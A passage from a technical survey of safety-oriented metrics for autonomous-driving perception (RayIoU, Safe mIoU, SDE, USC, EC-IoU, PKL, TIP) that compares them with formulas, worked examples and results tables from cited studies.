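RayIoU, a proposed replacement for mIoU, simulates a lidar by casting rays into both the predicted scene and the labelled one. For each ray, the evaluation records the distance to the first occupied voxel in each scene and that voxel's class. A ray is a true positive if the classes agree and the two distances differ by less than a tolerance. RayIoU is then calculated like mIoU, but from counts of rays instead of voxels, and the final score is the average over tolerances of 1, 2 and 4 m.

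Anything behind the first surface no longer affects that ray, so predicting a thicker wall does not raise the score. The tolerance also keeps the metric from penalizing thin surfaces so harshly. Occ3D's voxels are 0.4 m wide, so a thin wall that is off by one voxel now counts as correct at all three tolerances. The third repair is to start the rays from eight positions along the vehicle's path, including past and future ones, so that some reach surfaces the cameras cannot see at the current moment.

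The change reverses some rankings. SparseOcc, which Liu and colleagues introduced along with the metric, keeps only a small share of the voxels and draws thin surfaces:

| Model | mIoU | RayIoU |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet-Occ-Long | 39.3 | 32.6 |
| BEVFormer | 39.2 | 32.4 |
| FB-Occ | 39.1 | 33.5 |
| SparseOcc (8 frames) | 30.1 | 34.0 |

RayIoU's designers have an interest in a metric that favours their own model, but comparing each older model trained with and without the mask supports their case. Training with the mask raised FB-Occ's mIoU by 11 points but lowered its RayIoU from 35.6 to 33.5. It also lowered BEVFormer's RayIoU by about one point. The mask improved RayIoU for most foreground classes, such as buses, bicycles and trucks, but reduced it for the drivable surface and terrain, which the models drew too high and too thick. It is unknown which of the two versions would drive better.

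RayIoU measures geometry better than mean IoU does, and later papers such as *SuperQuadricOcc* (2025) report it, but Liu and colleagues did not compare it with driving performance. It scores a wall predicted 0.9 m too near the same as one predicted 0.9 m too far, although the second error can lead to a collision. Its 4 m tolerance allows much larger errors, as nuScenes does for boxes. It also weights all classes equally, as mean IoU does.

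Better scoring also cannot fully make up for incomplete labels. *UniOcc* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows a car whose label contains only part of the body, while a model predicted a fuller and more realistic shape. IoU may penalize the model for the difference, so the paper proposes additional scores that do not rely on such labels. The mask can also hide progress. *Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a generative model to an existing one, PanoOcc. This raised mIoU by about one point in the usual masked evaluation, but from 30.1 to 36.8 in regions the cameras could not see. The authors report that their predictions also helped a planner.

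### Penalties for dangerous confusions

Two proposals for camera images try to build danger into the score itself. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023), in *IDD-AW*, start from the fact that mIoU treats a car labelled as a bus like a car labelled as road. Their Safe mIoU uses a tree of classes with *n* = 4 levels, in which similar classes share a branch. The distance *d*(*c*, *s*) is half the number of steps between two classes in the tree. Truck and bus are 1 apart, pavement and motorcycle 3. Let *I*(*c*, *s*) be the number of pixels of true class *c* that the model labels as *s*, divided by the number of pixels that are either truly *c* or labelled *c*. The ordinary IoU is then *I*(*c*, *c*), and the safe version subtracts a penalty for each confusion:

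$$I^{\text{safe}}_c = I(c,c) - \sum_{s \neq c} \frac{d(c,s)}{n}\, I(c,s), \qquad \text{Safe mIoU} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} I^{\text{safe}}_c$$

For important classes, which by default are traffic participants and roadside objects, the sum includes all wrong labels. For other classes, such as sky, it includes only pixels that the model labels as an important class.

If a model labels 80 of 100 motorcycle pixels correctly, labels the other 20 as pavement, and labels nothing else as motorcycle, the IoU is 0.80 and the safe IoU is 0.80 − ¾ × 0.20 = 0.65. If the same error were between truck and bus, the safe IoU would be 0.75. The safe IoU can be negative for a class that a model confuses badly.

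Shaik and colleagues calculated Safe mIoU for a segmentation network on their own dataset of Indian roads in rain, fog, snow and low light. The network scored 64% on mIoU and 51% on Safe mIoU. For people in rain, the scores were 48% and 15%. The Safe mIoU formula only subtracts from mIoU, so any imperfect model will score lower on it. A drop is therefore weak evidence of the dangerous errors that they say mIoU overlooks. Stronger evidence would be two models that the metrics rank differently, where the one with the higher Safe mIoU drives more safely. Shaik and colleagues validated the metric only by comparing it with mIoU and showing example images.

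The tree is also a rough guide to danger, because it gives the same weight to a motorcycle labelled as pavement and to pavement labelled as a motorcycle. The first error can hide a rider from the planner, while the second is more likely to cause needless braking. The formula also doesn't account for where in the scene the confusion occurs.

Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, take location and clustering into account but treat all confusions alike. Their metric gives each image a verdict of safe or unsafe in three steps. It first discards errors outside a critical region, which in their test was the bottom centre of the image, 70% of its height and 60% of its width. It then discards errors on the edge of an object if the predicted class is the one on the other side of the edge, on the assumption that the planner keeps a sufficient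 distance anyway. Finally, it slides square windows over the image and looks for dense clusters among the errors that remain. If *e*(*i*, *j*) is 1 for such an error and 0 otherwise, the image is unsafe when

$$\max_{k \ge k_{\text{safe}}}\ \max_{G_k}\ \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{(i,j)\in G_k} e(i,j)\ \ge\ \alpha$$

where *Gₖ* is a window of *k* × *k* pixels and *α* the permitted density.

The size of object that matters determines the smallest window, *k*safe. In the paper's example, an image 1,080 pixels high covers 10 m at a distance of 50 m, so a pixel corresponds to 0.93 cm and a window of 20 pixels to about 19 cm. Larger windows need checking too, because four errors at the corners of a 3 × 3 square fill 44% of that square but at most a quarter of any 2 × 2 window. To save time, the algorithm starts with the whole image and skips every window size too large for the number of errors found so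 far to reach the density *α*.

Cheng and colleagues apply the metric to two street images from Cityscapes, with a smallest window of 20 pixels and a permitted density of 0.5. The network labelled 86% of the pixels correctly in the first image and 84% in the second, but the metric classified the first as unsafe and the second as safe. The example illustrates how the metric works, but it does not show that the classifications are right, because nobody tested either prediction by driving with it and the result depends on a critical region that the researchers chose by hand.

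### Mean IoU against driving

The evidence that mIoU misranks models by how dangerous they are is weaker than the evidence that detection scores do. No published study appears to correlate mIoU with closed-loop driving performance across a large set of models. Papers that report both often measure them in separate experiments. For example, *OccWAM* (2026) evaluates predicted occupancy on nuScenes and driving on Bench2Drive, with different sensor inputs for each. The studies closest to a direct test involve few models, and their results conflict.

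In an early experiment, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) tested how much segmentation a driving policy needs (*Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*). They used two networks in CARLA. The first turned camera images into class maps, and the second learned to drive from those maps by imitating about ten hours of expert driving. They trained both in one town and tested them in another, in unfamiliar weather and with 0, 65 or 220 other road users. An episode succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

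The policy succeeded in 50% of episodes with 14 classes and 6,400 finely labelled images, which would take people about 7,500 hours to annotate. It succeeded in 58% with six classes, most of them labelled only with rough boxes, and 1,600 images, which would take about 50 hours. The standard deviation across five training runs of the second version was 2.8 percentage points, so the difference is probably not due to random variation in training.

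The two versions differ in classes, number of images and label precision, but Behl and colleagues also varied these separately. Cutting the images from 6,400 to 1,600 made no clear difference, and replacing fine labels with boxes gave about the same overall success rate. To test the classes alone, they gave the policy perfect class maps from the simulator. Success rose slightly with seven or six classes instead of 14, partly because the 14-class policy drove more hesitantly and ran out of time more often. When they then merged lane markings with the road, leaving five classes, the success rate fell from 67% to 29%.

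Every map in that last test was perfect, so each would have had an mIoU of 100%. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a benchmark's classes are the ones a car needs. Of the trained networks, the coarse one may well have had a lower mIoU than the fine one, since a box around a pedestrian also covers background. But Behl and colleagues don't report mIoU for these networks, so the experiment is not direct evidence that mIoU misranks models.

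Dos Santos, Antonelo and Couto (2026) ran a more direct test in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of Bird's-Eye-View Maps from Cross-View Transformers*, comparing models that turn camera images into a map of the scene from above. They trained one driving policy on perfect maps from CARLA, then gave it each model's maps without retraining it. The policy used only three layers of the map: the road, the planned route and the lane boundaries. They ran five episodes per town, each ending at the destination or at the first infraction.

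| Source of the map | Mean IoU, town 1 | Distance, town 1 | Mean IoU, town 2 | Distance, town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer model | 0.764 | 159 m | 0.679 | 27 m |
| Six-layer model | 0.685 | 151 m | 0.635 | 52 m |
| Six-layer model, weighted training | 0.713 | 261 m | 0.636 | 106 m |
| Perfect map | 1 | 598 m | 1 | 604 m |

The three-layer model had the highest mean IoU in both towns but failed every episode. The weighted model, trained with more emphasis on rare manoeuvres such as turns, got furthest in both towns and was the only model to complete an episode, completing one.

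dos Santos and colleagues blame the averaging. Most of a route is straight, while the policy failed mainly at curves and junctions. At one curve, the two six-layer models had an IoU of 0.59 and 0.67 for the planned route and got through. At a left turn where both failed, they had 0.16 and 0.09. Overlap was thus informative at the places where the car had to turn.

Ordinary mean IoU did rank similar models correctly. Of the three six-layer models, the one trained on a smaller dataset came last in mean IoU and in distance in both towns. Mean IoU misranked the three-layer model, whose training drives lacked the steering disturbances used to train the two better six-layer models. A car that has drifted off its line needs a correct map from an unusual position, and those two models had been trained on such positions.

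This is a clear but small case of misranking. Almost every run with a predicted map failed, and the streets had no pedestrians, other vehicles or working traffic lights. The distances therefore reflect how well the car follows a road, not how often it would hit someone.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, provide evidence that is partly in favour of mIoU. They worked with TransFuser, an end-to-end system that learns to draw a map from above as an extra training task. During training, they also made its internal features resemble those of a large, pretrained vision model, and tried several such models as targets. They measured driving with NAVSIM's second version, which scores planned paths from 0 to 100 on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort:

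| Vision model used as target | Map mIoU | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, as a control | 30.7 | 82.0 |
| None | 36.4 | 83.6 |
| SAM3 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| DVGT | 39.1 | 89.0 |
| DINOv3 | 39.4 | 88.8 |

All five pretrained targets improved both the map and the driving score over the control. DVGT also raised the score in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings, from 22.1 to 24.8. But larger gains in mIoU did not reliably bring larger gains in driving score. SAM3 added half a point of mIoU and more than five points of driving score, while DINOv3 had 2.5 points more mIoU than SAM3 and no better driving score. The five targets' driving scores were within half a point of each other, and the target with the best map had the lowest. The map's IoU for pedestrians stayed below 0.5% with every target, so these mIoU figures reflect roads, walkways and vehicles and hardly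 depend on whether the system can recognize people.

When Zhang and colleagues left out the map-drawing task, the choice of target made more difference to the driving score, which ranged from 86.4 with SAM3 to 89.1 with DINOv3. SAM3 had produced the worst map of the five targets and DINOv3 the best, so in that comparison the target with the higher mIoU was also better for driving.

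## Metrics that weigh errors by their position relative to the car

AP does not account for how far away a missed object is or the direction in which a box is misplaced. Several metrics correct one or both of these faults using only the positions of the objects and the ego vehicle, so they need no planner or simulator.

### Giving near objects more weight

The simplest change is to weight each object by its inverse distance. Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, a team from Google and the robotaxi company Waymo, do this with a power of the distance *d*:

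$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{objects found}} 1/d^{\,\beta}}{\sum_{\text{all objects}} 1/d^{\,\beta}}$$

Precision changes in the same way, with each false positive weighted by its distance. The number of objects grows roughly with the square of the distance, so *β* = 2 would give each distance about the same total weight. Deng and colleagues chose *β* = 3 so that near objects would count for more.

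Suppose four cars stand 10, 20, 30 and 50 m away. A detector that misses only the farthest car has a weighted recall of 0.99, and one that misses only the nearest has 0.15. Ordinary recall is 0.75 for both.

The effect was smaller on real detectors. Deng and colleagues compared four lidar detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, and distance weighting alone did not change their ranking. It shrank the gap between the best and the worst from 14 points of AP to 2, because all four did well on near objects. So, at least in this small group, the better detectors were better on both near and far objects.

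### The distance to an object's edge

Distance weighting decides how much an object counts, but it still relies on IoU or centre distance to decide whether a box is good enough. Deng and colleagues therefore proposed the Support Distance Error (SDE), which measures how accurately a detector places the edge of an object as seen from the ego vehicle. It uses two distances:

- The lateral distance is the shortest distance from the object's boundary to a line through the ego vehicle's centre along its heading. A planner needs it to judge whether there is room to pass.
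- The longitudinal distance is the shortest distance from the boundary to a line through the same centre at right angles to the heading. It matters for speed and for the gap to the vehicle ahead.

If *D* is the distance to the true boundary and *D̂* the distance to the predicted one, the error is

$$\text{SDE} = \max\big(|D_{\text{lat}}-\hat D_{\text{lat}}|,\ |D_{\text{lon}}-\hat D_{\text{lon}}|\big)$$

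A positive difference means that the predicted edge is too near, and a negative one means that the predicted box leaves part of the object uncovered. The standard version of SDE takes the absolute value, which discards the sign. For the car in the earlier example, whose box is half a metre off along its length, SDE is 0.5 m whichever way the box is shifted, so it separates the two cases no better than IoU does. Deng and colleagues suggest that users who care about the sign could set separate limits for positive and negative errors.

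They tested SDE on recorded drives by enlarging the ego vehicle's box by 80% and calling every overlap with another object a collision. They then checked whether the boxes from PV-RCNN, one of the four detectors, produced the same collisions as the true shapes:

| | Mean IoU | Mean SDE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and true shape both overlap the enlarged vehicle | 0.903 | 0.114 m |
| Only one of them does | 0.904 | 0.162 m |

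IoU was the same whether or not the detector got the collision right, while SDE was 42% larger when the detector got it wrong. This is good evidence that SDE captures something IoU misses, but weaker evidence about safety. Some link between SDE and the collision results was almost guaranteed, because SDE measures where a box's near edge lies, and that mostly determines whether the box overlaps the enlarged vehicle. Also, most of the "collisions" are close passes. The second row combines missed overlaps with false ones, although a missed overlap could lead to a crash and a false one to needless braking.

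The same analysis found that even human-labelled boxes misplace the edge of objects 5 to 10 m away by 7.0 cm on average, because cars have rounded corners. PV-RCNN's boxes were off by 10.8 cm at that range. Deng and colleagues built StarPoly, a small network that replaces a detector's box with a contour. It takes the lidar points in and just around the box and predicts how far the object extends from the box's centre in each of 256 fixed directions. No contour labels exist to train it on, so the training objective favours contours that enclose every point the lidar recorded on the object in any frame, fit the visible side closely, and have a small area. StarPoly reduced PV-RCNN's error to 6.4 cm, slightly less than the error of the labelled boxes.

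To rank detectors, Deng and colleagues calculated AP with an SDE of at most 20 cm as the condition for a match, and added the distance weights:

| Detector | AP with IoU | AP with IoU, distance-weighted | AP with SDE, distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5F-MVF++ | 0.863 | 0.989 | 0.874 |
| MVF++ | 0.814 | 0.981 | 0.834 |
| PV-RCNN | 0.797 | 0.972 | 0.808 |
| PointPillars | 0.720 | 0.966 | 0.817 |

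PointPillars ranks last by a wide margin on ordinary AP, but it overtakes PV-RCNN by just under one point when SDE is combined with distance weighting. Deng and colleagues credit SDE for the swap because distance weighting alone did not produce it. But with SDE alone, PointPillars was still last, and it caught up only as the distance-weighting parameter *β* rose to 3. The top two detectors kept their places throughout.

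### Boxes that cover the whole object

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) treat the direction of an error as the main issue. Their Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC) require a predicted box to cover the object completely when seen from the ego vehicle. A box that does so counts as safe, even if it is too large or too close to the car.

The first check uses the camera view. A standard projection turns the eight corners of each 3D box into eight points in an image, and the smallest upright rectangle around them represents the box. The predicted rectangle should enclose the true one. The share that it covers is the intersection over ground truth:

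$$\text{IoGT} = \frac{\text{area shared by both rectangles}}{\text{area of the true rectangle}}$$

Unlike IoU, this ratio does not fall when the predicted rectangle is too large.

An image has no depth, however, and a box that is twice as far away and twice as large looks the same. The top view therefore adds a condition on distance. The nearest point of the predicted box must be no farther away than the nearest point of the object. In addition, the sides of the two boxes that face the ego vehicle must not cross, because a slightly rotated box could have a near corner and still leave another corner of the object exposed. The average distance ratio (ADR) measures how nearly a box meets the distance condition. It compares the nearest point *c* and the outermost visible corners *l* and *r* of the true box *G* and the predicted box *P*:

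$$\text{ADR} = \Big(\prod_{i\in\{c,l,r\}} \min\big(1,\ \tfrac{\|v_G^i\|}{\|v_P^i\|}\big)\Big)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{USC} = \text{IoGT}\times\text{ADR}$$

where ‖*v*‖ is the distance of a point from the ego vehicle. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, print the ratio with "max" instead of "min". This must be a misprint, since boxes that are too far away would then get full marks, and the text describes a score that stops at 1.

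USC applies only to boxes matched to an object, so on its own it doesn't count missed objects or phantoms. The overall score, NDS-USC, accounts for them by averaging NDS with the mean USC over all classes.

### Overlap weighted toward the near side

Because USC stops at 1, it cannot rank two boxes that both cover the object. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, proposed a graded alternative, the Ego-Centric IoU. It gives each point of the true object a weight that depends on its distance *ρ* from the ego vehicle, relative to the distance *ρ_G* of the object's centre:

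$$\omega = \Big(\frac{\rho_G}{\rho}\Big)^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{EC-IoU} = \frac{A_\omega(P\cap G)}{A_\omega(G)+A(P)-A(P\cap G)}$$

*A* is an ordinary area seen from above, and *A_ω* is a weighted one. When *α* = 0, the formula is the ordinary IoU, and a larger *α* gives the near side more influence. The exact weighted area is hard to compute, so Liao and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the ordinary area by the geometric mean of the weights at the corners.

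If the 4.5 m car from the earlier example is 2 m wide, its rear is 10 m from the ego vehicle and *α* = 4, its area is 9 m² and its weighted area is 9.50. A box shifted half a metre toward or away from the ego vehicle shares 8 m² with the car and has 1 m² outside it, so the denominator is 9.50 + 1 = 10.50 in both cases. If the box is too near, it covers the near end of the car, so the mean weight of the shared area is 1.13 and EC-IoU is 8 × 1.13 / 10.50 = 0.86. If it is too far, the mean weight is 0.96 and EC-IoU is 0.73.

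The table compares the metrics on these two boxes, and on a third that covers the car but starts 3 m too near. For USC, it assumes a camera mounted lower than the car's roof:

| Predicted box | IoU | SDE | USC | EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted 0.5 m nearer | 0.80 | 0.5 m | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Shifted 0.5 m farther | 0.80 | 0.5 m | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Stretched 3 m toward the ego vehicle | 0.60 | 3.0 m | 1.00 | 0.61 |

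Only USC and EC-IoU score the first two boxes differently. Tanaka and colleagues' nuPlan experiment suggests this distinction is justified, since moving nearby objects farther away worsened the planner's performance and moving them closer did not.

### Which detectors change places

On KITTI, two camera-based detectors switched rank when Liao and colleagues replaced IoU with EC-IoU in the matching rule. PGD had a higher AP than SMOKE on cars with IoU (12.8% against 12.0%) but a lower one with EC-IoU (14.5% against 16.8%). Both detectors are weak by these scores. On nuScenes, all four detectors tested, two of them lidar-based, had much lower EC-IoU than IoU on trucks (0.67 against 0.75 for the best detector), though the two values were close for cars and pedestrians. A truck's size may make its near side harder to cover.

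The 2026 paper extends the comparison to nine detectors on nuScenes. Liao and colleagues report that PGD and BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, score well on mAP and NDS but less well on mean USC. Some apparent improvements from one detector to another are also smaller on NDS-USC. Camera-based detectors as a group do better on USC than on IoU or position error, because USC tolerates boxes that are too large or too near.

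Their training experiments show a clearer reversal in ranking. After the same extra training with EC-IoU, the camera-based detector PETR scored higher than PGD on NDS (52.4% to 48.9%), but PGD scored higher on NDS-USC (65.3% to 64.7%). This disagreement alone does not show which detector is more dangerous. The evidence for trusting NDS-USC comes from a simulation in which it tracked collisions more closely than NDS did, with a correlation of 0.925 compared with 0.806.

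TUMTraf, a benchmark recorded at an intersection near Munich, tests detectors that combine a vehicle's own sensors with lidar and cameras mounted beside the road. For objects visible from the vehicle, adding roadside lidar to the vehicle's lidar raised mAP from 57.0% to 67.5%. When Liao and colleagues matched boxes by EC-IoU, mAP rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the vehicle.

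### Training a driving system on EC-IoU

A metric can also serve as a training objective. With the same amount of extra training, PGD and PETR improved slightly more on both standard and safety scores with EC-IoU than with their original objectives. Results were less uniform in an earlier test on KITTI, where EC-IoU training improved PGD's overall results but lowered its EC-IoU-based AP for pedestrians from 5.6% to 5.3%, perhaps because the dataset contains few pedestrians close to the car.

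The most interesting result concerns SparseDrive, an end-to-end system that detects objects, maps the road and plans a path. Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to the detection part of its training and left the rest alone. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Training | NDS | EC-IoU | Collision rate | Distance from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.43% | 42.46% | 0.111% | 0.59 m |
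| With EC-IoU, *α* = 2 | 51.68% | 43.15% | 0.086% | 0.60 m |
| With EC-IoU, *α* = 4 | 51.46% | 43.25% | 0.078% | 0.60 m |

NDS fell by about one point while the collision rate fell by 30%. A developer choosing among these versions by NDS would have picked the one whose plans collided most often. Both changes grew with *α*, as expected if the weighting caused them.

But the collision rate comes from an open-loop evaluation, which compares each planned path with the recorded movements of other road users and counts overlaps in the next few seconds. The rates are also very small, about 11 and 8 collisions per 10,000 plans, and Liao and colleagues do not report how much they varied between runs. In *SparseDrive*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) had reported a rate of 0.08% for the small version of their system with its original training, about the same as the best EC-IoU result. The ten-run average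 is the better baseline, but the difference shows how easily such small rates change. Sun and colleagues also warn that open-loop evaluation "cannot comprehensively represent the model performance".

In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) tested SparseDrive in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that puts the ego vehicle on a collision course. SparseDrive crashed in 52.7% of runs. Its 0.1% collision rate comes from ordinary recorded traffic, where hardly any situation calls for an emergency manoeuvre, so a 30% reduction in that rate is weak evidence of how often it would crash in emergencies. Liao and colleagues did not test their retrained version in closed loop.

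### Distance as a stand-in for danger

Distance is a crude measure of danger. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 72 km/h, with a parked car 5 m to its side and a stationary car 40 m ahead in its lane. It will reach the car ahead in two seconds and pass the parked car without touching it. But with *β* = 3, the parked car gets 512 times the weight of the car ahead.

Deng and colleagues partly answer this objection by also calculating SDE for a later moment. They move the predicted boundary with the object's recorded motion and measure its distance from where the ego vehicle will be then. A car that is far away now but about to cross the vehicle's path is therefore judged at close range. However, the calculation uses the vehicle's recorded path, so it does not show what would happen if the vehicle drove differently.

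EC-IoU ranks possible boxes for the same object but doesn't rank objects against each other, because the centre of every object has a weight of 1. For distant objects, it is almost identical to IoU. These properties make it safer to use, but they also mean that it gives no extra weight to the stationary car 40 m ahead. In 2024, Liao and colleagues proposed adjusting *α* to the time left before a collision and combining EC-IoU with weights for whole objects. The 2026 paper still lists time to collision, road layout and the intentions of other road users as future work.

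Another objection is that a score which favours near, oversized boxes may reward needless braking. The stretched box in the example gets a full USC score, yet it leaves the planner 7 m instead of 10 m. Deng and colleagues note that a box protruding into the vehicle's path can cause sudden braking and a collision from behind, and found that PV-RCNN's boxes were already more often too large than too small. Simulation results partly support this objection. When Schreier and colleagues weighted AP by inverse distance, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with the Driving Score fell. They explain that the weighting rewards defensive driving, in which the vehicle completes less of its route.

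Liao and colleagues have two replies. First, half of NDS-USC is still NDS, which penalizes phantom objects and errors in size and position. Second, EC-IoU counts the area of a box outside the object in its denominator, so only a perfect fit scores 1, and the stretched box scores 0.61. The SparseDrive results also support them, since training with EC-IoU moved the planned paths only about 1 cm farther from the human drivers' paths. Widespread needless braking would probably have moved them more, although an average over ordinary driving could hide a few hard stops.

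## Metrics that ask how the planned path changes

Distance weighting can give a parked car beside the ego vehicle more weight than a stationary car ahead in its lane, even though only the car ahead affects how the planner steers and brakes. Planner-centric metrics account for this difference by running a planner twice, once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and measuring how much the two plans differ.

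### Two plans for the same moment

The best-known metric of this kind is Planning KL-Divergence (PKL), which Philion and colleagues introduced in 2020. PKL uses a neural network planner that works on a top-down view of the scene. The planner takes as input a simple map and the bounding boxes of all objects at five moments over the past two seconds. For each quarter-second step of the next four seconds, it gives the probability that the ego vehicle will be in each cell of a grid. The grid extends 60 m ahead, 17 m behind and 38.5 m to each side, and has about 66,000 cells, each 0.3 m wide.

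Philion and colleagues trained the network on true objects and 1.2 million recorded paths. They used the paths of every labelled moving car, not only the recording vehicle, because this improved the planner more than any other choice they tested. On new scenes, the cell the network rated most likely was on average 1.27 m from where the recording vehicle went.

To score a detector, let *P* be the planner's probabilities given the true objects and *Q* its probabilities given the detected ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far *Q* departs from *P*, and PKL adds it up over the future time steps Δ:

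$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}(P_\Delta \,\|\, Q_\Delta), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where *i* runs over the grid cells. PKL is zero if the detections are perfect, and higher values are worse.

Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a car that is slowing down, and only three cells matter at one future moment: one short of the expected position, one at it, and one beyond it.

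| Detector output | Short | Expected | Beyond | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects correct | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Phantom car 30 m behind | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Car ahead placed too near | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.46 |
| Car ahead placed too far away | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.46 |

In the third row, for example, the divergence is 0.10 ln(0.10/0.80) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.10) + 0, or 1.46. The phantom behind the vehicle produces a divergence close to zero.

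The formula contains only the ego vehicle's plan because the terms for other road users cancel out. Philion and colleagues start from the joint probability of all road users' future positions. They then assume that everyone acts on what they observe at the start and does not react to anything during the next four seconds, which makes each road user's future independent of the others'. A perception error affects only the ego vehicle's information, so the terms for other road users are identical in *P* and *Q*.

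The assumption is reasonable over a few seconds, but it excludes some ways an error can cause a crash or be corrected. If a phantom object makes the ego vehicle brake hard, PKL does not account for whether the driver behind can stop. It also does not account for the detector finding a missed car half a second later.

### Which errors change the plan

Philion and colleagues first checked that PKL responds to ordinary errors. They added random noise to the position, heading and size of the true boxes in nuScenes, deleted boxes at random and added boxes where there was no object. PKL got worse with each kind of error, as NDS did, and it penalized heading errors more heavily than NDS did.

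Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, choosing them by distance or by speed. NDS hardly varied with the choice of vehicles, while PKL penalized the removal of near or fast ones more. When they removed objects one at a time, the object that mattered most was not always the closest. They also placed a one-metre phantom object at each position around the ego vehicle in turn, and the most harmful positions lay mostly along the ego vehicle's likely path.

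Real detections gave similar results. MEGVII, a leading detector at the time, did worst when a false detection directly ahead made a truck appear to be reversing, so the planner predicted a stop. It did best when the ego vehicle was waiting at a traffic light and false detections of pedestrians nearby did not change the plan. Philion and colleagues add that a robotaxi needs to recognize people on the pavement, and they offer PKL as an alternative to existing metrics, not as the only one to use.

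They also tested PKL against human judgement. Crowd workers watched two-second animations of the same scene with two different sets of errors and chose the more dangerous set. The study covered 75 scenes, all chosen because PKL and NDS ranked the two sets differently, and 79% of the 730 responses matched PKL's ranking. This would be very unlikely by chance, even if each scene counts as a single vote.

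The result shows that PKL fits people's intuitions better than NDS where the two conflict, but not how often they conflict for real detectors. The errors were artificial, with exactly one phantom in every frame, so many comparisons may have depended mainly on where the phantom was, which NDS does not take into account. Philion and colleagues also admit that some workers may not have understood the task. One worker commented that the car "runs into an object", although the animations showed detection errors, not collisions.

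PKL also has a practical drawback: unlike AP, it requires a confidence cut-off for each detector, because a planner needs a definite list of objects. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) re-scored entries to the nuScenes detection challenge with PKL and found that the cut-off strongly affected the score. For one lidar-based detector, PKL was 0.66 with a cut-off of 0.4 for cars and 2.02 with 0.1. They used the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall, which gave close to the best PKL for each of the three detectors they examined.

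### A changed plan is not the same as harm

The last two rows of the three-cell example have the same divergence, but in one the ego vehicle brakes early and stops short, while in the other it brakes late and may hit the car ahead. PKL measures how much the plan changes but not whether the new plan is more dangerous.

PKL, where lower is better, can even improve as the detections get worse. Guo and colleagues placed a ring of phantom cars 3 m from the ego vehicle. PKL rose from 199 with five cars to 217 with ten, then fell to 179 with thirty. They suggest that the planner searches for a path through a few cars but no longer plans to move when there are many. With the ring at 20 m, adding phantom cars always raised PKL.

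Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, argue that the size of a change in a car's behaviour is a poor measure of the harm it does. A phantom traffic cone might send a car on a long but harmless detour, while another error might shift its path only slightly but make it hit a real cone. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, an error that switches the side changes the path a great deal without doing any harm.

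Their metric, named TIP after the paper's title, uses the planner's internal costs. Many planners assign each candidate path a utility, which falls with the risk of collision, discomfort and lack of progress, and choose the path with the highest expected utility. Let *a*\* be the best path given the true objects. Its lead over another path *a* is

$$\xi(a) = \mathbb{E}[U(a^*)] - \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

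and TIP is the largest loss of lead that the perception error causes:

$$\text{TIP} = \min_a \big[\,\xi_{\text{detected}}(a) - \xi_{\text{true}}(a)\,\big]$$

TIP is zero at best, and lower values are worse.

In an example adapted from the paper, a cone stands 2 to 3 m left of the path of a 2 m wide vehicle. Driving on has a utility of 0, or −100 if the vehicle hits the cone, and braking hard has a utility of −5. With the cone in its true position, the utility of driving on is 5 higher than that of braking. If the detector places the cone a metre too close to the path, the vehicle can still pass, so the difference is unchanged and TIP is 0. If it places the cone directly in the path, the utility of driving on is 95 lower than that of braking, and TIP is −95 − 5 = −100.

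TIP can therefore change even when the chosen path does not. In one of Li and Yang's simulated errors, a phantom vehicle appeared on each side of the ego vehicle, which kept driving straight ahead as it would have without them. PKL was −0.248 and TIP was −61.654 (Li and Yang print PKL with a minus sign, so lower is worse for both metrics). The scales are different, but Li and Yang's own detector averaged −8.1 on PKL and −10.5 on TIP in their tests on real data. Compared with those averages, the error was tiny on PKL and very large on TIP.

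This case shows that the metrics measure different things, but it is not clear that TIP is the better guide. The vehicle drove the same path either way, so the phantoms did no harm. TIP reflected that the path had become much less attractive to the planner, which could matter if a further error made the planner choose a different one. A case from real data is more convincing evidence for TIP. A phantom appeared in front of a slowly moving vehicle and made it brake abruptly. Because the vehicle was already slow, braking hardly changed its position, so PKL was only −0.802, but TIP was −115.42.

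PKL can also overstate an error. If the detections in the three-cell example made the planner almost certain of the expected position, with probabilities of 0.0001, 0.9998 and 0.0001, the divergence would be 1.20, nearly as high as for braking late, even though the most likely position would not change. Li and Yang found such cases when they applied both metrics to PKL's own planner, including some in which the vehicle was standing still.

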